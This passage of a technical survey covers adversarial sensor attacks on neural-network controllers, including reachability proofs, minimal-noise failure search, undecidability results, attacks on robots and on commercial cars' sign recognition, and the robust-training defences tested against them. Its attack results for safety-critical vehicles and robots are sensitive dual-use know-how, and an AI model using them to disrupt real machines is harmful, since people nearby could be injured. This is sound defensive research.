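By symmetry, the smallest possible next state is −0.3099. Both values lie inside the interval, so the interval is invariant, meaning that a loop that starts in it stays there throughout the attack.

The check fails with 0.30 in place of 0.31, because the largest next state is 0.3008. It succeeds for every limit from 0.309, the resting point under a constant bias of 0.1, to 1.20, the state beyond which that bias makes the loop diverge. Wang and colleagues' certificate also gives an invariant set, which they obtained from sums of absolute weights. The worst case was immediately clear here because the loop is monotone, but most loops with several state variables are not.

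### Reachability analysis

Reachability analysis follows a whole set of states through the loop instead of a single state. With false measurements of size up to $\varepsilon$, it works as follows:

1. Enclose all permitted starting states in a box, which is a range for each state variable.
2. Widen the ranges of the measured variables by $\varepsilon$ and compute limits on everything the network could output for such readings.
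3. Pass the original box and the range of control inputs through the plant's equations, and enclose the result in a new box.
4. Check that the new box contains no unsafe state, and repeat from step 2.

In *Verification-Guided Safety-Repair of Learned Controllers*, Kresse, Vertovec and colleagues (2026) compute two enclosures per step. One contains the states at the next control update, and the other contains all the states the plant passes through on the way. The second is needed because a robot may be clear of a wall at two successive updates but hit it in between.

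If every enclosure up to step $T$ avoids the unsafe states, the loop is safe for $T$ steps. The proof extends to unlimited time if the enclosure at some step lies within the previous one, because the loop can then reach no new states. The interval of 0.31 passes this test at the first step. Kresse and colleagues point out that a safe loop can still fail the safety check, because the enclosure may contain unsafe states that no real run reaches.

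Such false alarms arise easily. Suppose a program bounds the two terms of the one-neuron loop separately. For $|x_t|\le 0.31$, the first term is at most 0.372 and the second at most $0.3\tanh(0.41) = 0.117$, so the program limits the next state to 0.489. This limit allows for an impossible case in which the plant is at 0.31 but its neuron receives −0.41. Starting the next step from 0.489, the program gets 0.745, then 1.10 and 1.57. If the state must stay below 1, the program raises an alarm at the third step, although the true state never exceeds 0.31.

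With several variables, the shape of the box causes a further error, called the wrapping effect. If a loop only rotates its two-variable state by 45 degrees at each step, a square set of states needs a box 1.41 times as wide after one step. The next step rotates the whole box, including corners that no run can reach. After ten steps, the box is 32 times as wide as the true set.

Better programs preserve the connection between the state and the control input. One way is to write $\tanh s = s - e$ and to bound only the error $e$. For $|x|\le 0.45$ the neuron's input is at most 0.55 and the error at most 0.0495, which gives

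$$|x_{t+1}| \le 0.9\cdot 0.45 + 0.3\cdot 0.1 + 0.3\cdot 0.0495 = 0.4498.$$

The program has now proved that an interval of 0.45 is invariant. This interval is wider than necessary, but the limits no longer grow from step to step. With this enclosure, however, the check fails for every interval if the perturbations can exceed 0.104, half of the 0.208 that the loop can withstand. Between these two values, the loop is safe but the program cannot prove it.

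*Backward Reachability Analysis for Neural Feedback Loops* (Rober, Everett and How, 2022) describes a false alarm with another cause. A robot passes an obstacle on one side or the other, depending on where it starts. A single convex set that contains both groups of paths also contains the obstacle between them, so the forward analysis cannot certify that the robot is safe.

Rober and colleagues work backwards from the obstacle. They first ignore the network and use only the limits on the control input to find a box of states from which the plant could reach the obstacle in one step. Within this box, an existing program, CROWN, bounds the network's output between two linear functions. Solving two linear optimisation problems per state variable then shrinks the box to states from which some control between those bounds leads to the obstacle. Repeating this gives the states that might reach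 the obstacle in two steps, three steps, and so on. The plant is safe if none of these sets overlaps its starting set. The method certified a simulated ground robot for which two methods that work forwards from the starting set had failed, and a refinement step reduced the excess size of the sets by up to 88%. The method requires a linear plant, so the proof for the robot covers a linearised model.

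### The least noise that causes a failure

All of these methods fix the size of the perturbation and check whether the loop is safe. *Provable observation noise robustness for neural network control systems* (2024) instead looks for the smallest perturbation that makes the loop unsafe. The method returns a sequence of false readings that causes a failure, and a proof that no sequence with smaller errors causes one from the same starting state within the same number of steps.

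The method requires a network that chooses from a finite list of actions, such as pushing a cart left or right. A false reading then affects the plant only if it changes the chosen action. Each state therefore has only as many successors as there are actions, however many perturbations are possible, and the possible runs form a tree. For a cart with two actions, there are 32,768 runs of 15 steps. If the network could output any force within a range, the tree would have infinitely many branches at every step.

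For each branch, the search finds the smallest perturbation that makes the network choose that branch's action. It uses a verification program for single networks, which checks whether any reading within a given distance of the true one leads to the action and, if so, returns one. The search repeatedly halves the range of candidate distances until it has found the smallest to within 0.01% of the variable's range.

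The search ranks runs by their largest perturbation, not by the sum of their perturbations, and always extends the lowest-ranked unfinished run. Suppose one path to a crash needs no noise at the first step and 0.9% at the second, while another needs 0.5% and then 0.6%. The search starts with the noise-free step, finds that continuing would take 0.9%, switches to the other path and reaches the crash at 0.6%. It would have reached any crash with a smaller maximum earlier, so the first crash it finds has the smallest maximum perturbation. If the analyst stops the search early, the level reached so far is a proven lower limit on the perturbation needed for a crash.

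The paper applies the method to four simulated systems: the cart-pole, a lunar lander, an aircraft collision-avoidance system and a formation flight in which one aircraft must hold its position near another. For collision avoidance, the search runs backwards from collisions, which are far fewer than the possible starting positions. The least noise that led to a collision was 0.63% of each variable's range, or 2.3 degrees for an angle. When only the bearing of the other aircraft could be wrong, the smallest error that led to a collision was 4.96 degrees.

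The paper's introduction says that noise below 1% of each range was enough in its evaluation of the four systems. This conflicts with its result for the formation flight, where the least noise that was enough was 7.1%. The cart-pole trials below needed 1.6%.

No failure in any of the four systems came from a single false reading. In collision avoidance and formation flight, most failing runs needed noise at more than three quarters of their steps. The largest perturbation often came at the start of the run for the lander and the formation flight, but tended to come near the end for the other two. A rule of attacking close to the moment of danger would therefore have failed for half of the systems.

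Because the minimum is known, ordinary attacks can be judged against it. The paper tests three such attacks on 50 cart-pole trials in which the proven minimum was 1.6%.

| Method | Noise at the first success | Noise at which all trials succeeded |
|---|---|---|
| Exact search | 1.6% | 1.6% |
| Network trained as an adversary | 1.65% | 2.5% |
| Planned attack on a critical stretch of steps | 13.2% | 18.5% |
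| PGD whenever the controller strongly prefers one action | 14.7% | 23.9% |

Someone who tested the controller only with the last attack, by Lin and colleagues, would have overestimated its tolerance about ninefold. The comparison is slightly unfair to the last two attacks, because they were also designed to falsify as few readings as possible. They typically changed about eight readings, but the exact search found failing runs with as few as six changed.

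The proof holds for only one starting state, and the paper looks for the worst starting state by sampling. In collision avoidance, this search usually stopped at 0.65% and missed the 0.63% case, which lay in a region where the minimum changes abruptly from one state to the next. On the standard cart-pole, the proof covers only fifteen steps, or 0.3 seconds. The resonance attack of Wang and colleagues took up to 50 seconds to build up, so a longer attack might succeed with less noise. The paper also had to replace the formation controller's continuous outputs with 16 fixed combinations. With the original controller, the resulting false readings brought the aircraft close to each other but never caused a collision.

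### Proving that a bad run exists

Some controllers fail even when their readings are correct. In *Worrisome Properties of Neural Network Controllers and Their Symbolic Representations* (2023), Cyranka, Church and Lessard examined controllers with a high average return, where return is the total reward over a run. They searched for starting states from which the loop stays away from its target for the whole run. They call such a run a persistent solution. If it repeats exactly, it is a periodic orbit and continues forever.

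An evolutionary search generates the candidates, which must then be confirmed with interval arithmetic. Following a run step by step works, but the wrapping effect keeps widening the interval bounds. One run of 1,000 steps required 163 bits of precision, about three times the usual amount.

For a periodic orbit there is a better way. Cyranka and colleagues treat all the states of the orbit as unknowns in one system of equations, in which each state leads to the next and the last leads back to the first. Errors then do not pass through the whole run. Write the system as $H(x)=0$, let $\bar x$ be an approximate solution, and let $A$ be an approximate inverse of the derivative $H'(\bar x)$. The computer has to find numbers $Y$, $Z_0$ and $Z_2$ such that

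$$|A H(\bar x)| \le Y, \qquad |1 - A H'(\bar x)| \le Z_0, \qquad |A\,(H'(\bar x + s) - H'(\bar x))| \le Z_2$$

for every $|s|\le r$. If $Z_0+Z_2<1$ and $Y/(1-Z_0-Z_2)\le r$, there is exactly one true solution within $r$ of $\bar x$, and it lies no further away than $Y/(1-Z_0-Z_2)$. The reason is that the correction from $x$ to $x - AH(x)$ is then a contraction, so repeating it converges to a solution.

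A resting point is the simplest case. The earlier network $u = -0.3x + 0.01\sin(30x)$, which was accurate to 0.01 and still left the loop about 0.076 from its target, has a resting point where

$$H(x) = 0.1x - 0.01\sin(30x) = 0.$$

With $\bar x = 0.076$, $A = 3.4$ and $r = 0.001$, we can take $Y = 0.00004$, $Z_0 = 0.005$ and $Z_2 = 0.031$. The quotient $Y/(1 - Z_0 - Z_2)$ is then 0.0000415, which proves that the true loop has a resting point within 0.00005 of 0.076. A loop that starts at this resting point never reaches its target.

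The main test case was a pendulum that has to swing up and balance. Cyranka and colleagues trained a large network by reinforcement learning, fitted short formulas and a ten-neuron network to its behaviour, and tuned these copies for average return. They also tested a formula published by Landajuela and colleagues. All their own training used a simulator with 0.05-second steps that updates the velocity first and then uses the new velocity to update the position. The second column of results comes from a simulator with the same step size that uses the old velocity to update the position.

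| Controller | Mean return, training simulator | Mean return, other simulator |
|---|---|---|
| Large network | −149 | −138 |
| Formula by Landajuela and colleagues | −150 | −703 |
| Ten-neuron network | −157 | −304 |
| Own formula, evolutionary tuning | −165 | −659 |
| Own formula, gradient tuning | −207 | −604 |

The published formula performs as well as the large network on the training simulator. Cyranka and colleagues proved that on the other simulator the formula has periodic orbits that never reach the upright position. They proved the same for both simulators with time steps from 0.01 down to 0.001 seconds. The two simulators approach the same physical motion as the steps get shorter, so these orbits are probably not a numerical artefact. For the gradient-tuned formula, the team found such orbits on the training simulator too.

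One of the worst returns, −9,869.6 for one of the paper's own formulas over 1,000 steps on the training simulator, deserves less weight. It equals $-\pi^2$ per step, the reward for a pendulum that hangs motionless with no torque. Both printed formulas output zero torque at that point, but near it they push in the direction of the motion, as a controller must to swing the pendulum up, so even a tiny nudge would start the pendulum swinging.

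Cyranka and colleagues conjecture that robustness increases with the number of parameters, which would explain why the simpler controllers had more persistent bad runs. The average returns on both of their test systems fit this conjecture, but the worst runs fit it less well. On a cart that has to swing up a pole, a network with 25 neurons had a run with a return of about −2.7 million on one simulator, against −41,000 for the formula. With half the time step, the large network's worst run was about 35 times as bad as the formula's. Another possible explanation is that the formulas and small networks had an extra round of optimisation for average return on a single simulator, which may have fitted them to its peculiarities.

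The tools are also less able to confirm bad runs for large networks. Cyranka and colleagues could not compute guaranteed penalties for the large network's persistent runs on the cart because the wrapping effect was too strong. They did prove that the network has periodic orbits on the cart, in the training simulator and others. To their knowledge, this was the first such proof for a deep network controller.

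### What no algorithm can decide

Better enclosures and faster computers will reduce the number of unanswered cases but cannot eliminate them. In 2024 Schilling and Zimmermann proved in *The Reachability Problem for Neural-Network Control Systems* that no algorithm can decide for every loop whether it ever reaches a given set of states. This holds even for a plant that simply takes the network's output as its next state, and for ReLU networks with integer weights, three inputs, three outputs and six hidden layers. It also holds when the loop starts from a single known state. The result extends to loops under attack, because an algorithm that handled perturbations would also have to handle a perturbation bound of zero.

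Their proof turns the network into a computer. A two-counter machine is a simple program that can add one to either of two counters, subtract one, or jump to another line if a counter is zero. Such machines can carry out any computation, and it has long been known that no algorithm can decide for all of them whether they eventually stop. The three state variables hold the line number and the two counters, and one pass through the network executes one line. To recognise line $\ell$, for example, ReLU neurons can compute

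$$a_\ell = \max\big(0,\ \max(0,p-\ell+1) - 2\max(0,p-\ell)\big),$$

which is 1 if the line number $p$ equals $\ell$ and 0 for every other whole number. The network then adds $a_\ell$ to a counter or subtracts it. The loop reaches the final line exactly if the program stops, so an algorithm for the loop would also decide the question about the program.

The proof depends on unlimited time, counters of unlimited size and exact arithmetic. A real controller stores numbers with finite precision in a limited range, so the question is decidable in principle, but the search required is usually too large to carry out. The theorem also does not rule out a proof for a particular loop, as the interval of 0.31 shows.

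For some plants, Schilling and Zimmermann give a procedure that will eventually find a reachable target state if there is one, but may run forever if there is none. Computer scientists call such a problem semi-decidable. The procedure examines all runs of one step, then all runs of two steps, and so on. When the target states are failures, it may therefore never confirm that a loop is safe. It works for plants whose behaviour a finite automaton can check by reading the binary digits of the numbers involved. These include plants that switch between several linear rules, such as some models of adaptive cruise control.

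### The scale of verification in 2026

In *Verification of Closed-loop Systems with Neural Network Controllers*, Manzanas Lopez, Musau and colleagues (2019) published a set of test problems with plants of two to six state variables and networks of eleven to a few hundred neurons. They warned that simply connecting a program for networks to a program for plants leads to severe overestimation. In one problem, a car has to keep its distance for five seconds after the car in front brakes, and the proof took 305 seconds.

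Sasaki and colleagues report an annual comparison in which the same problem now takes between 0.1 and 3.2 seconds, though on different computers. Four tools attempted 12 problems. The plants have up to 12 state variables, and the networks have at most 1,000 neurons and five hidden layers. The table below gives six of the problems.

| Problem | State variables | Control steps | Result |
|---|---|---|---|
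| Car following | 6 | 50 | all four tools proved it safe |
| Single pendulum | 2 | 20 | three tools proved that it meets its requirement |
| Airplane | 12 | 20 | three tools proved a violation |
| Quadrotor | 12 | 50 | two tools proved that it meets its requirement, in 33 seconds and 58 minutes |
| Cart-pole | 4 | 500 | one tool succeeded, for a reduced starting set |
| Spacecraft docking | 4 | 40 | no tool succeeded |

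The difficulty depends on more than the number of state variables. The cart-pole controller acts every 0.02 seconds, and each of its 500 steps adds enclosure error. CORA succeeded only after the range of each starting variable was cut to 40% of its original width, which leaves 2.6% of the original volume. For the spacecraft, simulated runs looked stable, but CORA's enclosures grew without limit. Sasaki and colleagues attribute the difficulty to the requirement, which is nonlinear in the state variables. It sets a speed limit that rises with distance, and both speed and distance are square roots of sums of squares.

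Tools often reduce enclosure error by splitting the starting set into smaller boxes and analysing each one separately. The tool that needed 58 minutes for the quadrotor used 1,024 boxes. Halving every range doubles the number of boxes for each uncertain variable, so splitting requires much more computation in high dimensions. The training method also affects how long the analysis takes. CORA took 412 seconds for a navigation network trained in the ordinary way and 2.3 seconds for one trained on sets of states.

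The single pendulum shows how much a proof depends on the exact model. Three tools verified a controller that updates its torque every 0.05 seconds. In a fourth tool, which modeled continuous updates, the same network violated its requirement. A proof for one timing therefore does not protect against the timing attack of Bak and colleagues.

The tools solved nearly the same problems in 2025 and 2026, although one tool became two to four times faster on several of them. Many of the controllers attacked in simulation are still outside the range of these problems. The largest network input in the comparison has 12 numbers, while the Half Cheetah controller takes 17 and the pendulum controller that reads camera images takes 42,336.

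None of the 12 problems includes a false measurement. The uncertainty is mainly in the starting state, though one vehicle problem adds a tiny acceleration error and an aircraft problem includes the pilot's choice of acceleration. A controller that passes may therefore still fail when an attacker changes its readings. To cover such attacks, a tool would have to widen the network's input range at every step, but the enclosures for the cart-pole and the spacecraft are already too wide even without this widening.

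## Tests on physical systems and industrial data

Proofs and simulated attacks apply to a mathematical model of the system. A real machine has friction, delays and sensor errors that the model omits or approximates, so researchers have to test whether a failure found in simulation also occurs on the machine. The hardware tests described here consist of tens of runs, far fewer than a simulator allows.

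### A virtual sensor for fuel injection

In *Neural Network Virtual Sensors for Fuel Injection Quantities with Provable Performance Specifications* (2020), Wong, Schneider and colleagues from Carnegie Mellon University and the car-parts maker Bosch used industrial data to train a network to estimate how much fuel enters an engine. Engineers call such an estimator a virtual sensor. The network's inputs are a short series of readings from one physical sensor and a single reading from another. It has only 32 hidden neurons because it must fit in an engine controller.

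The team based the permitted errors on the noise they had observed, allowing 1% for each reading in the series and 0.1% for the other sensor. On 1,000 test examples, the mean relative error was 6.61% without added errors and 8.76% with random ones. PGD raised it to 43.88%. The network is small enough for an exact calculation of the worst case, which was 45.63%, so PGD came close to the maximum.

Small injections contribute the most to that average. The attacked estimate was wrong by an average of 119% in the lowest fifth of the range and 14.7% in the highest fifth. Multiplying each percentage by a typical injection quantity for that part of the range gives an error of about 12% to 14% of the largest possible injection across the whole range.

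These figures describe an estimator run on recorded data, not an engine in closed loop. The effect on an engine would depend on how the controller used the estimate. If the controller corrects the next injection by a tenth of the estimated error, a single estimate that is 44% too high cuts that injection by 4.4%, and later correct estimates restore the fuel. If every estimate is 44% too high, feedback cannot remove the error, because the controller acts only on the estimate. It keeps cutting until the estimate matches the target, and the engine gets only 69% of the intended fuel.

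Wong and colleagues acknowledge that a virtual sensor may never meet worst-case inputs in practice. They aimed to specify performance under noise, and also trained a version with a proven limit on its error.

### A robot whose controller the attacker cannot inspect

Safe reinforcement learning trains a controller to earn rewards while keeping violations of a safety rule below a limit. In *Demonstration-Guided Observation Attacks on Black-Box Safe Reinforcement Learning Controllers for Robotic Systems*, Fan, Jiang and colleagues attacked these controllers with models learned from recordings of safe runs, without access to the controllers' internals. They began with five simulated tasks. The table gives the average number of steps per run that broke the safety rule, with the largest errors shown in their main comparison.

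| Task | Violation | Without attack | Under attack |
|---|---|---|---|
| CarCircle | crossing a side boundary | 1.14 | 124.80 |
| DroneCircle | crossing a side boundary | 0.16 | 54.82 |
| CarRun | leaving a corridor or speeding | 0.10 | 256.62 |
| DroneRun | leaving a corridor or speeding | 0.00 | 256.14 |
| MetaDrive | driving faster than 10 km/h | 0.01 | 11.93 |

A run lasts at most 300 steps in the first four tasks and 1,001 in MetaDrive. At smaller error sizes, the attack sometimes did no more harm than random errors, and in three of the 15 combinations of task and error size it did less. The reward was a poor indicator of violations. On MetaDrive it fell by only 4% at the largest error size, and on DroneRun it rose with error size even as violations became far more frequent.

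The physical test used a ROSMASTER R2, a small wheeled robot, on an indoor track. Its controller receives a camera image compressed to 128 numbers, plus the robot's forward speed and turning rate. The robot drove segments of up to 300 steps. The test measured the share of those 300 steps at which the robot exceeded a speed or turning limit or was no longer driving because it had left the track.

| Errors added to the network's input | Segments that left the track | Average cost |
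|---|---|---|
| None | 0 of 20 | 9.0% |
| Random | 0 of 5 | 8.0% |
| Chosen to change the action as much as possible (two attacks) | 10 of 25 | 34.7% and 30.8% |
| Chosen to break the safety rule | 17 of 19 | 65.2% |
| The same, with access to the controller's gradients | 5 of 5 | 81.9% |

The cost includes the steps that the robot does not drive after leaving the track, so a cost of 65.2% does not mean that it was speeding for two thirds of the time. Under this attack, the robot lasted a median of 93 steps, and leaving the track at step 93 already adds a cost of 69% for the steps not driven. The number of exits is easier to interpret. With the same access, an attacker caused far more exits by choosing errors to break the safety rule than by choosing errors to change the action as much as possible.

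These results all come from one robot on one track. Five runs with random errors are a weak control, because even if random errors caused an exit in 45% of runs, all five would stay on the track about 5% of the time. A test with errors twice as large is more convincing. The attack, this time with access to the gradients, caused exits in 9 of 9 segments, while random errors caused exits in 0 of 9. Fan and colleagues did not alternate attacked and unattacked runs, so a draining battery or a change in lighting could have affected the comparison. However, every session ended with an unattacked run, and the robot stayed on the track in all of these.

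The most important limitation for practical security is that the team changed the 130 numbers after the camera image had been compressed. An attacker would need control of the software at that point to do the same, and there may be no real scene that produces the altered numbers. The test therefore shows that the controller is fragile, but not that someone could exploit this by altering what the camera sees.

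### A walking robot

In *Rethinking Robustness Assessment*, Shi, Zhang and colleagues (2024) directly compared simulation and hardware. They attacked the four-legged robot ANYmal, whose controller had already been used in the DARPA Subterranean Challenge, a competition for robots in underground environments. A second network, trained in simulation, falsified the robot's estimate of its orientation by up to 3 degrees and sent it walking commands of up to 0.5 m/s. To keep the attack realistic, the team limited how fast these signals could change. Motion capture showed that the robot's own orientation estimate was sometimes wrong by almost 3 degrees, even on a flat indoor floor.

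The simulated robot fell when the attack added orientation errors of up to 3 degrees. The real robot also lost its balance, but the team stopped the run before it fell, to protect the hardware. Both robots stayed up when the team scaled the errors down to at most 2 degrees, so the simulation correctly predicted the outcome at both sizes. However, the smaller attack was a rescaled version of the larger one, and an attack trained for a 2-degree limit might still succeed. The real robot's own estimation errors may also have added to the attack's, so its total error could have exceeded 3 degrees.

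Within these limits, neither false orientations nor harmful commands alone toppled the robot in simulation. The estimator's ordinary errors are about as large as the attacker's, but to topple the robot they would have to follow a harmful sequence and coincide with harmful commands.

Engineers often look for weaknesses by hand, and Shi, Zhang and colleagues tested how well that works. They gave 100 volunteers with a background in robotics five minutes each to topple a simulated robot with a simpler controller. The volunteers could push the robot with up to 100 newtons in each direction and change its commands. Three succeeded, and their robots stayed up for between 4 and 11.5 seconds on average. A trained attack program with similar limits needed 1.38 seconds.

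### From the detector to the vehicle

Both robots failed because of modest errors in the network's input. In a car, more software usually lies between a camera network and the brakes. *Securing (Vision-Based) Autonomous Systems* (Lopez Pellicer, Angelov and Suri) argues that errors in perception rarely stay isolated and that planning and control can amplify them. *Does Physical Adversarial Example Really Matter to Autonomous Driving?* (Wang, Luo and colleagues, 2023) measured how attacks that hide stop signs from an object detector affect the vehicle, and found that the attacks known at the time had no effect.

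Researchers printed altered stop signs, filmed them beside a real road and recorded how often each detector found the sign at each distance. They then used these detection rates in a simulated car with tracking, planning and control software. The five combinations of attack and detector had success rates between 5.2% and 71.2% against the detector alone. None of them made the simulated car run the stop sign in any of the ten runs at each speed (25, 30 and 35 mph).

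One reason is tracking, which combines detections from successive camera frames. In a typical setting, the software starts tracking an object after four detections in a row and drops it only after six misses in a row. If an attack hides the sign in 71.2% of frames, independently of one another, the chance that the sign is hidden in six given frames is $0.712^6$, or 13%. At 9.6% of frames, the chance is less than one in a million.

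The other reason is the distance at which the car must decide. A car with speed $v$ and braking deceleration $a$ needs a distance of

$$d = \frac{v^2}{2a}$$

to stop. At 30 mph and 6 m/s², this is 15 m. One of the attacks worked well at long range, but between 15 and 20 m the detector still found the sign in 90.4% of frames. By the time the car had to brake, it was already tracking the sign.

The result depends on these settings. At 35 mph, reducing the deceleration from 6 to 3.4 m/s² increases the stopping distance from 20 to 36 m, so the car has to recognise the sign from further away. An existing attack caused no violations with the harder braking, but with the gentler braking it caused them in 20% of runs with one tracker setting and 50% with another.

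Wang, Luo and colleagues also redesigned the attacks to work at the distances that matter for braking. Averaged over the speeds at which the undisturbed car stopped, violations rose from zero to about 70%. For one detector, the success rate rose only from 41.0% to 62.3%, but violations at 35 mph rose from 0% to 100%. Predicting the vehicle's behaviour therefore requires knowing at what distances the detector's errors occur, as well as its average error rate.

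In the pedestrian tests, the existing attack already caused collisions in about 47% of runs on average, and the redesigned version raised this to 82%. The software that compensated for missed stop signs often failed to compensate for missed pedestrians.

The simulation may also have understated the strength of the stop-sign attacks, because it modeled the detector's misses as independent from frame to frame. Consecutive frames from a real camera look almost the same, so misses probably cluster. If they came in very long blocks, the chance of six in a row would be close to the single-frame rate of 71% instead of 13%.

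Recent studies also test the whole loop. *AD$^2$* (2026) considers tests on recorded drives insufficient and compares the performance of complete driving systems with and without attacks in closed-loop simulation. *ReasonBreak* (2026) studies driving networks that combine vision, language and reasoning. Because even an unattacked run can drift from its reference, the study first subtracts that drift, then counts an attack as successful only if the average extra deviation stays above a threshold over several consecutive steps. This keeps momentary fluctuations from counting as successes and late failures from being averaged away over the whole run.

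### Commercial cars

Researchers have attacked commercial systems on real roads since at least 2019, when *Fooling a Real Car with Adversarial Traffic Signs* reported that altered signs consistently fooled a production car's perception system. In *Revisiting Physical-World Adversarial Attack on Traffic Sign Recognition* (2024), Wang, Xie and colleagues examined how general such results are by testing four recent car models with stop and speed-limit signs that carried patterns meant to hide the signs. They repeated each of 30 combinations three times.

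The attack failed every time in 28 of the 30 combinations and succeeded every time in the other two. The overall success rate was 6.67%, whereas the papers that introduced the methods had reported an average of 51.6% on networks for which the patterns were not designed. Those earlier rates did not predict which methods would work. The method with an earlier rate of 89.8% fooled none of the cars, and the two successful combinations used methods with earlier rates of 18.9% and 46.1%.

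One possible explanation is memory. Three of the four cars kept a sign in memory after detecting it for a second, even if it then disappeared for a minute, and cleared it only after passing its position. An attacker who wants to hide a sign must therefore succeed every time the car could recognise it. With ten independent opportunities and a 90% chance of hiding the sign at each, the attack succeeds only 35% of the time. Memory makes attacks with fake signs easier. If the car has a 10% chance of accepting a fake sign at each of ten independent opportunities, it accepts the sign at least once 65% of the time.

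But memory cannot explain all the results, because the one car without it resisted every attack and both successful attacks were against a car that had it. Differences between the detectors and the networks used to design the attacks probably mattered too.

The tests measured whether the dashboard showed the sign, not how the car moved. The cars travelled at 5 mph. At that speed, a car takes 22 seconds to cover 50 m, compared with less than 4 seconds at 30 mph. The slow approach gave the cars more opportunities to recognise the sign, so hiding attacks might succeed more often at normal speeds.

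All the failures described here happened in deliberate tests, not in everyday use.

### What simulations leave out

An inaccurate model usually makes a simulated attack less effective on the real machine, but the machine may still be more vulnerable than the model. In the oscillating loop $x_{t+1} = -0.81x_{t-1} + \delta_t$, errors that change sign every two steps cause a deviation of $5.26\varepsilon$. Suppose the real machine instead obeys

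$$x_{t+1} = 0.4x_t - 0.81x_{t-1} + \delta_t.$$

The real machine's oscillations die away just as fast, but each takes about 4.7 steps instead of four, so the attack drifts out of phase with them. The deviation settles at $3.0\varepsilon$, whereas the worst sequence for the real machine causes a deviation of $6.7\varepsilon$. An engineer who saw only the first figure might wrongly conclude that the simulation was too pessimistic. An attack that responds to the machine's current state, like the one on the walking robot, can adjust its timing and may be less affected.

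The effect of a sensor delay depends on how strongly the controller reacts. For the plant $x_{t+1} = 1.2x_t + u_t$ with $u_t = -0.9(x_t+\delta_t)$, sensor errors $|\delta_t| \le \varepsilon$ can move the state at most $1.29\varepsilon$ from rest. If the controller receives each reading one step late, the loop is still stable but oscillates, and the limit rises to $14.8\varepsilon$. With the weaker controller $u_t = -0.3(x_t+\delta_t)$, the limit is $3\varepsilon$ with or without the delay. A simulation that omits delays can therefore greatly underestimate the harm for some controllers and be exact for others.

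Computing an attack can cause delay. Nguyen, Lee and Husain (2026), in *Experimental Evaluation of Security Attacks on Self-Driving Car Platforms*, ran PGD on the onboard computer of a small road-following vehicle. Processing time per frame rose by 3,360%, and the frame rate fell by 68.5%. The false images and the delay together changed the steering value by an average of 0.42. In a separate test, delay alone reduced the frame rate by 75.4% and changed the steering by less than 0.1. This suggests that the false images caused most of the deviation, unless the two effects reinforce each other. The deviation is a difference in steering values and does not measure how far the vehicle left its path.

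A filter that averages the last two readings cancels an error that changes sign at every step, but it does not reduce a constant offset, which is the worst attack on the one-neuron loop. Averaging also makes the controller respond later, with the same risks as any other delay.

Actuator limits reduce the harm from a brief error, but they also limit the correction. In the earlier pendulum example, the brief error of 1 radian would give the pendulum a speed of 0.2 radians per second with an unlimited motor, compared with 0.03 with the 3.27 N m motor. But if every reading is wrong by 0.2 radians, the unlimited motor holds the pendulum at a lean of 22 degrees, while the pendulum falls with the 3.27 N m motor.

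## Defences tested against these attacks

A designer can try to protect a loop by changing how its network is trained, repairing the finished controller, or checking signals while the loop runs. Most defences tested so far assume that a false reading differs from the true one by at most a known bound $\varepsilon$. Anomaly detection does not require this assumption, but it depends on detecting the attack.

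### Robust training

State-adversarial regularisation, which Zhang and colleagues proposed for reinforcement learning in 2020, penalises a network whose action changes when its input changes slightly. During training, the network $\pi$ usually outputs a probability distribution over actions instead of a single action. The method adds this term to the ordinary training loss:

$$c\,\max_{|\delta|\le\varepsilon} D\big(\pi(x),\ \pi(x+\delta)\big).$$

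$D$ is the Kullback–Leibler (KL) divergence, a measure of how much two distributions differ, and $c$ sets the weight of the penalty. If both are normal with standard deviation $\sigma$, $D$ is the squared distance between their means divided by $2\sigma^2$, and the penalty discourages a steep response.

A flatter network is not always safer in a control loop. For the plant $x_{t+1}=1.2x_t+u_t$ with $u_t=-k(x_t+\delta_t)$, $|\delta_t|\le\varepsilon$ and $k$ between 0.2 and 1.2, false readings can move the state at most $k\varepsilon/(k-0.2)$ from rest. Lowering $k$ from 0.9 to 0.3 cuts the error that a false reading causes in the action to a third, but raises this limit from $1.29\varepsilon$ to $3\varepsilon$. At $k=0.2$ the loop no longer returns to its target. The penalty depends only on the network's output, so the rest of the training loss has to keep the response strong enough.

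In adversarial training, the network learns from runs in which an attack falsifies the readings. It may learn to resist that attack but remain vulnerable to others. Bak and colleagues found such a gap in a network retrained to withstand false readings.

*Demonstration-Guided Observation Attacks on Black-Box Safe Reinforcement Learning Controllers for Robotic Systems* tested both methods on six defended controllers that Liu and colleagues had released for each task. It used the attack based on recordings of safe runs, without access to the controller's internals. The table gives the average number of steps per run, out of at most 300, at which the vehicle broke its safety rule. Each figure comes from 50 runs of a single trained network, with errors of up to 0.10 in each input.

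| Training | CarCircle | DroneCircle | DroneRun |
|---|---|---|---|
| Undefended | 96.8 | 43.2 | 65.6 |
| Adversarial, against attacks that raise reward | 66.6 | 29.1 | 210.3 |
| Adversarial, against attacks that raise safety cost | 65.1 | 43.2 | 108.2 |
| With random errors | 71.9 | 46.7 | 259.2 |
| Regularised, version "kl" | 56.1 | 15.3 | 28.6 |
| Regularised, version "klmc" | 0.8 | 9.9 | 0.0 |
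| Regularised, version "klmr" | 31.3 | 13.8 | excluded |

Regularisation reduced violations in all eight combinations that can be compared in the table. Adversarial training, including the version with random errors, reduced them in four of nine combinations and increased them in another four. It helped against random errors on CarCircle, where the adversarially trained networks had between 0.1 and 15 violations per run and the undefended network had 48, so testing only with random errors would have overstated its benefit.

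The poor results of adversarial training on DroneRun call for some caution, because the figure of 65.6 understates how vulnerable the undefended drone was. In a separate test of 20 runs with errors of the same size, random errors alone caused 128.8 violations per run in that drone, and the attack caused 267.1 when it could use the network's gradients. Adversarial training may therefore have left the drone about as vulnerable as before, rather than more vulnerable.

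Although regularisation succeeded, it also reduced the drone's reward without an attack on DroneRun to 553, from 1,137 for the undefended network. Fan and colleagues excluded one version because its reward was close to zero. On this task a violation means leaving a corridor or flying too fast, so a drone that flies slowly has more room for error however it responds to false readings. Their results for CarRun suggest that driving slowly can prevent many violations by itself. Controllers that another training method had made slower, with 7% to 15% less reward, had no violations at errors of up to 0.10, even when the attacker had their gradients. At 0.20 they had between 29 and 68, compared with 257 for the faster controller.

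The low figures may not be worst cases either. Giving the attack access to gradients raised the best CarCircle result from 0.8 to 7.5 violations, still far below the 96.8 recorded without a defence. For three of the nine adversarially trained networks, the attacker did better at every error size with recordings of an undefended controller than with recordings of the target itself.

Fan and colleagues also tried to protect the recordings by adding noise or mixing in random behaviour. On DroneCircle, this weakened the attack in 14 of 15 combinations but made the recordings much less useful to honest users. A controller trained to imitate the altered recordings earned at most 387, compared with 740 for clean recordings. On DroneRun, the altered recordings often made the attack stronger. An attacker could also switch to recordings of another safe controller for the same task, which were typically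 just as useful for the attack.

### Training with a guaranteed limit on the error

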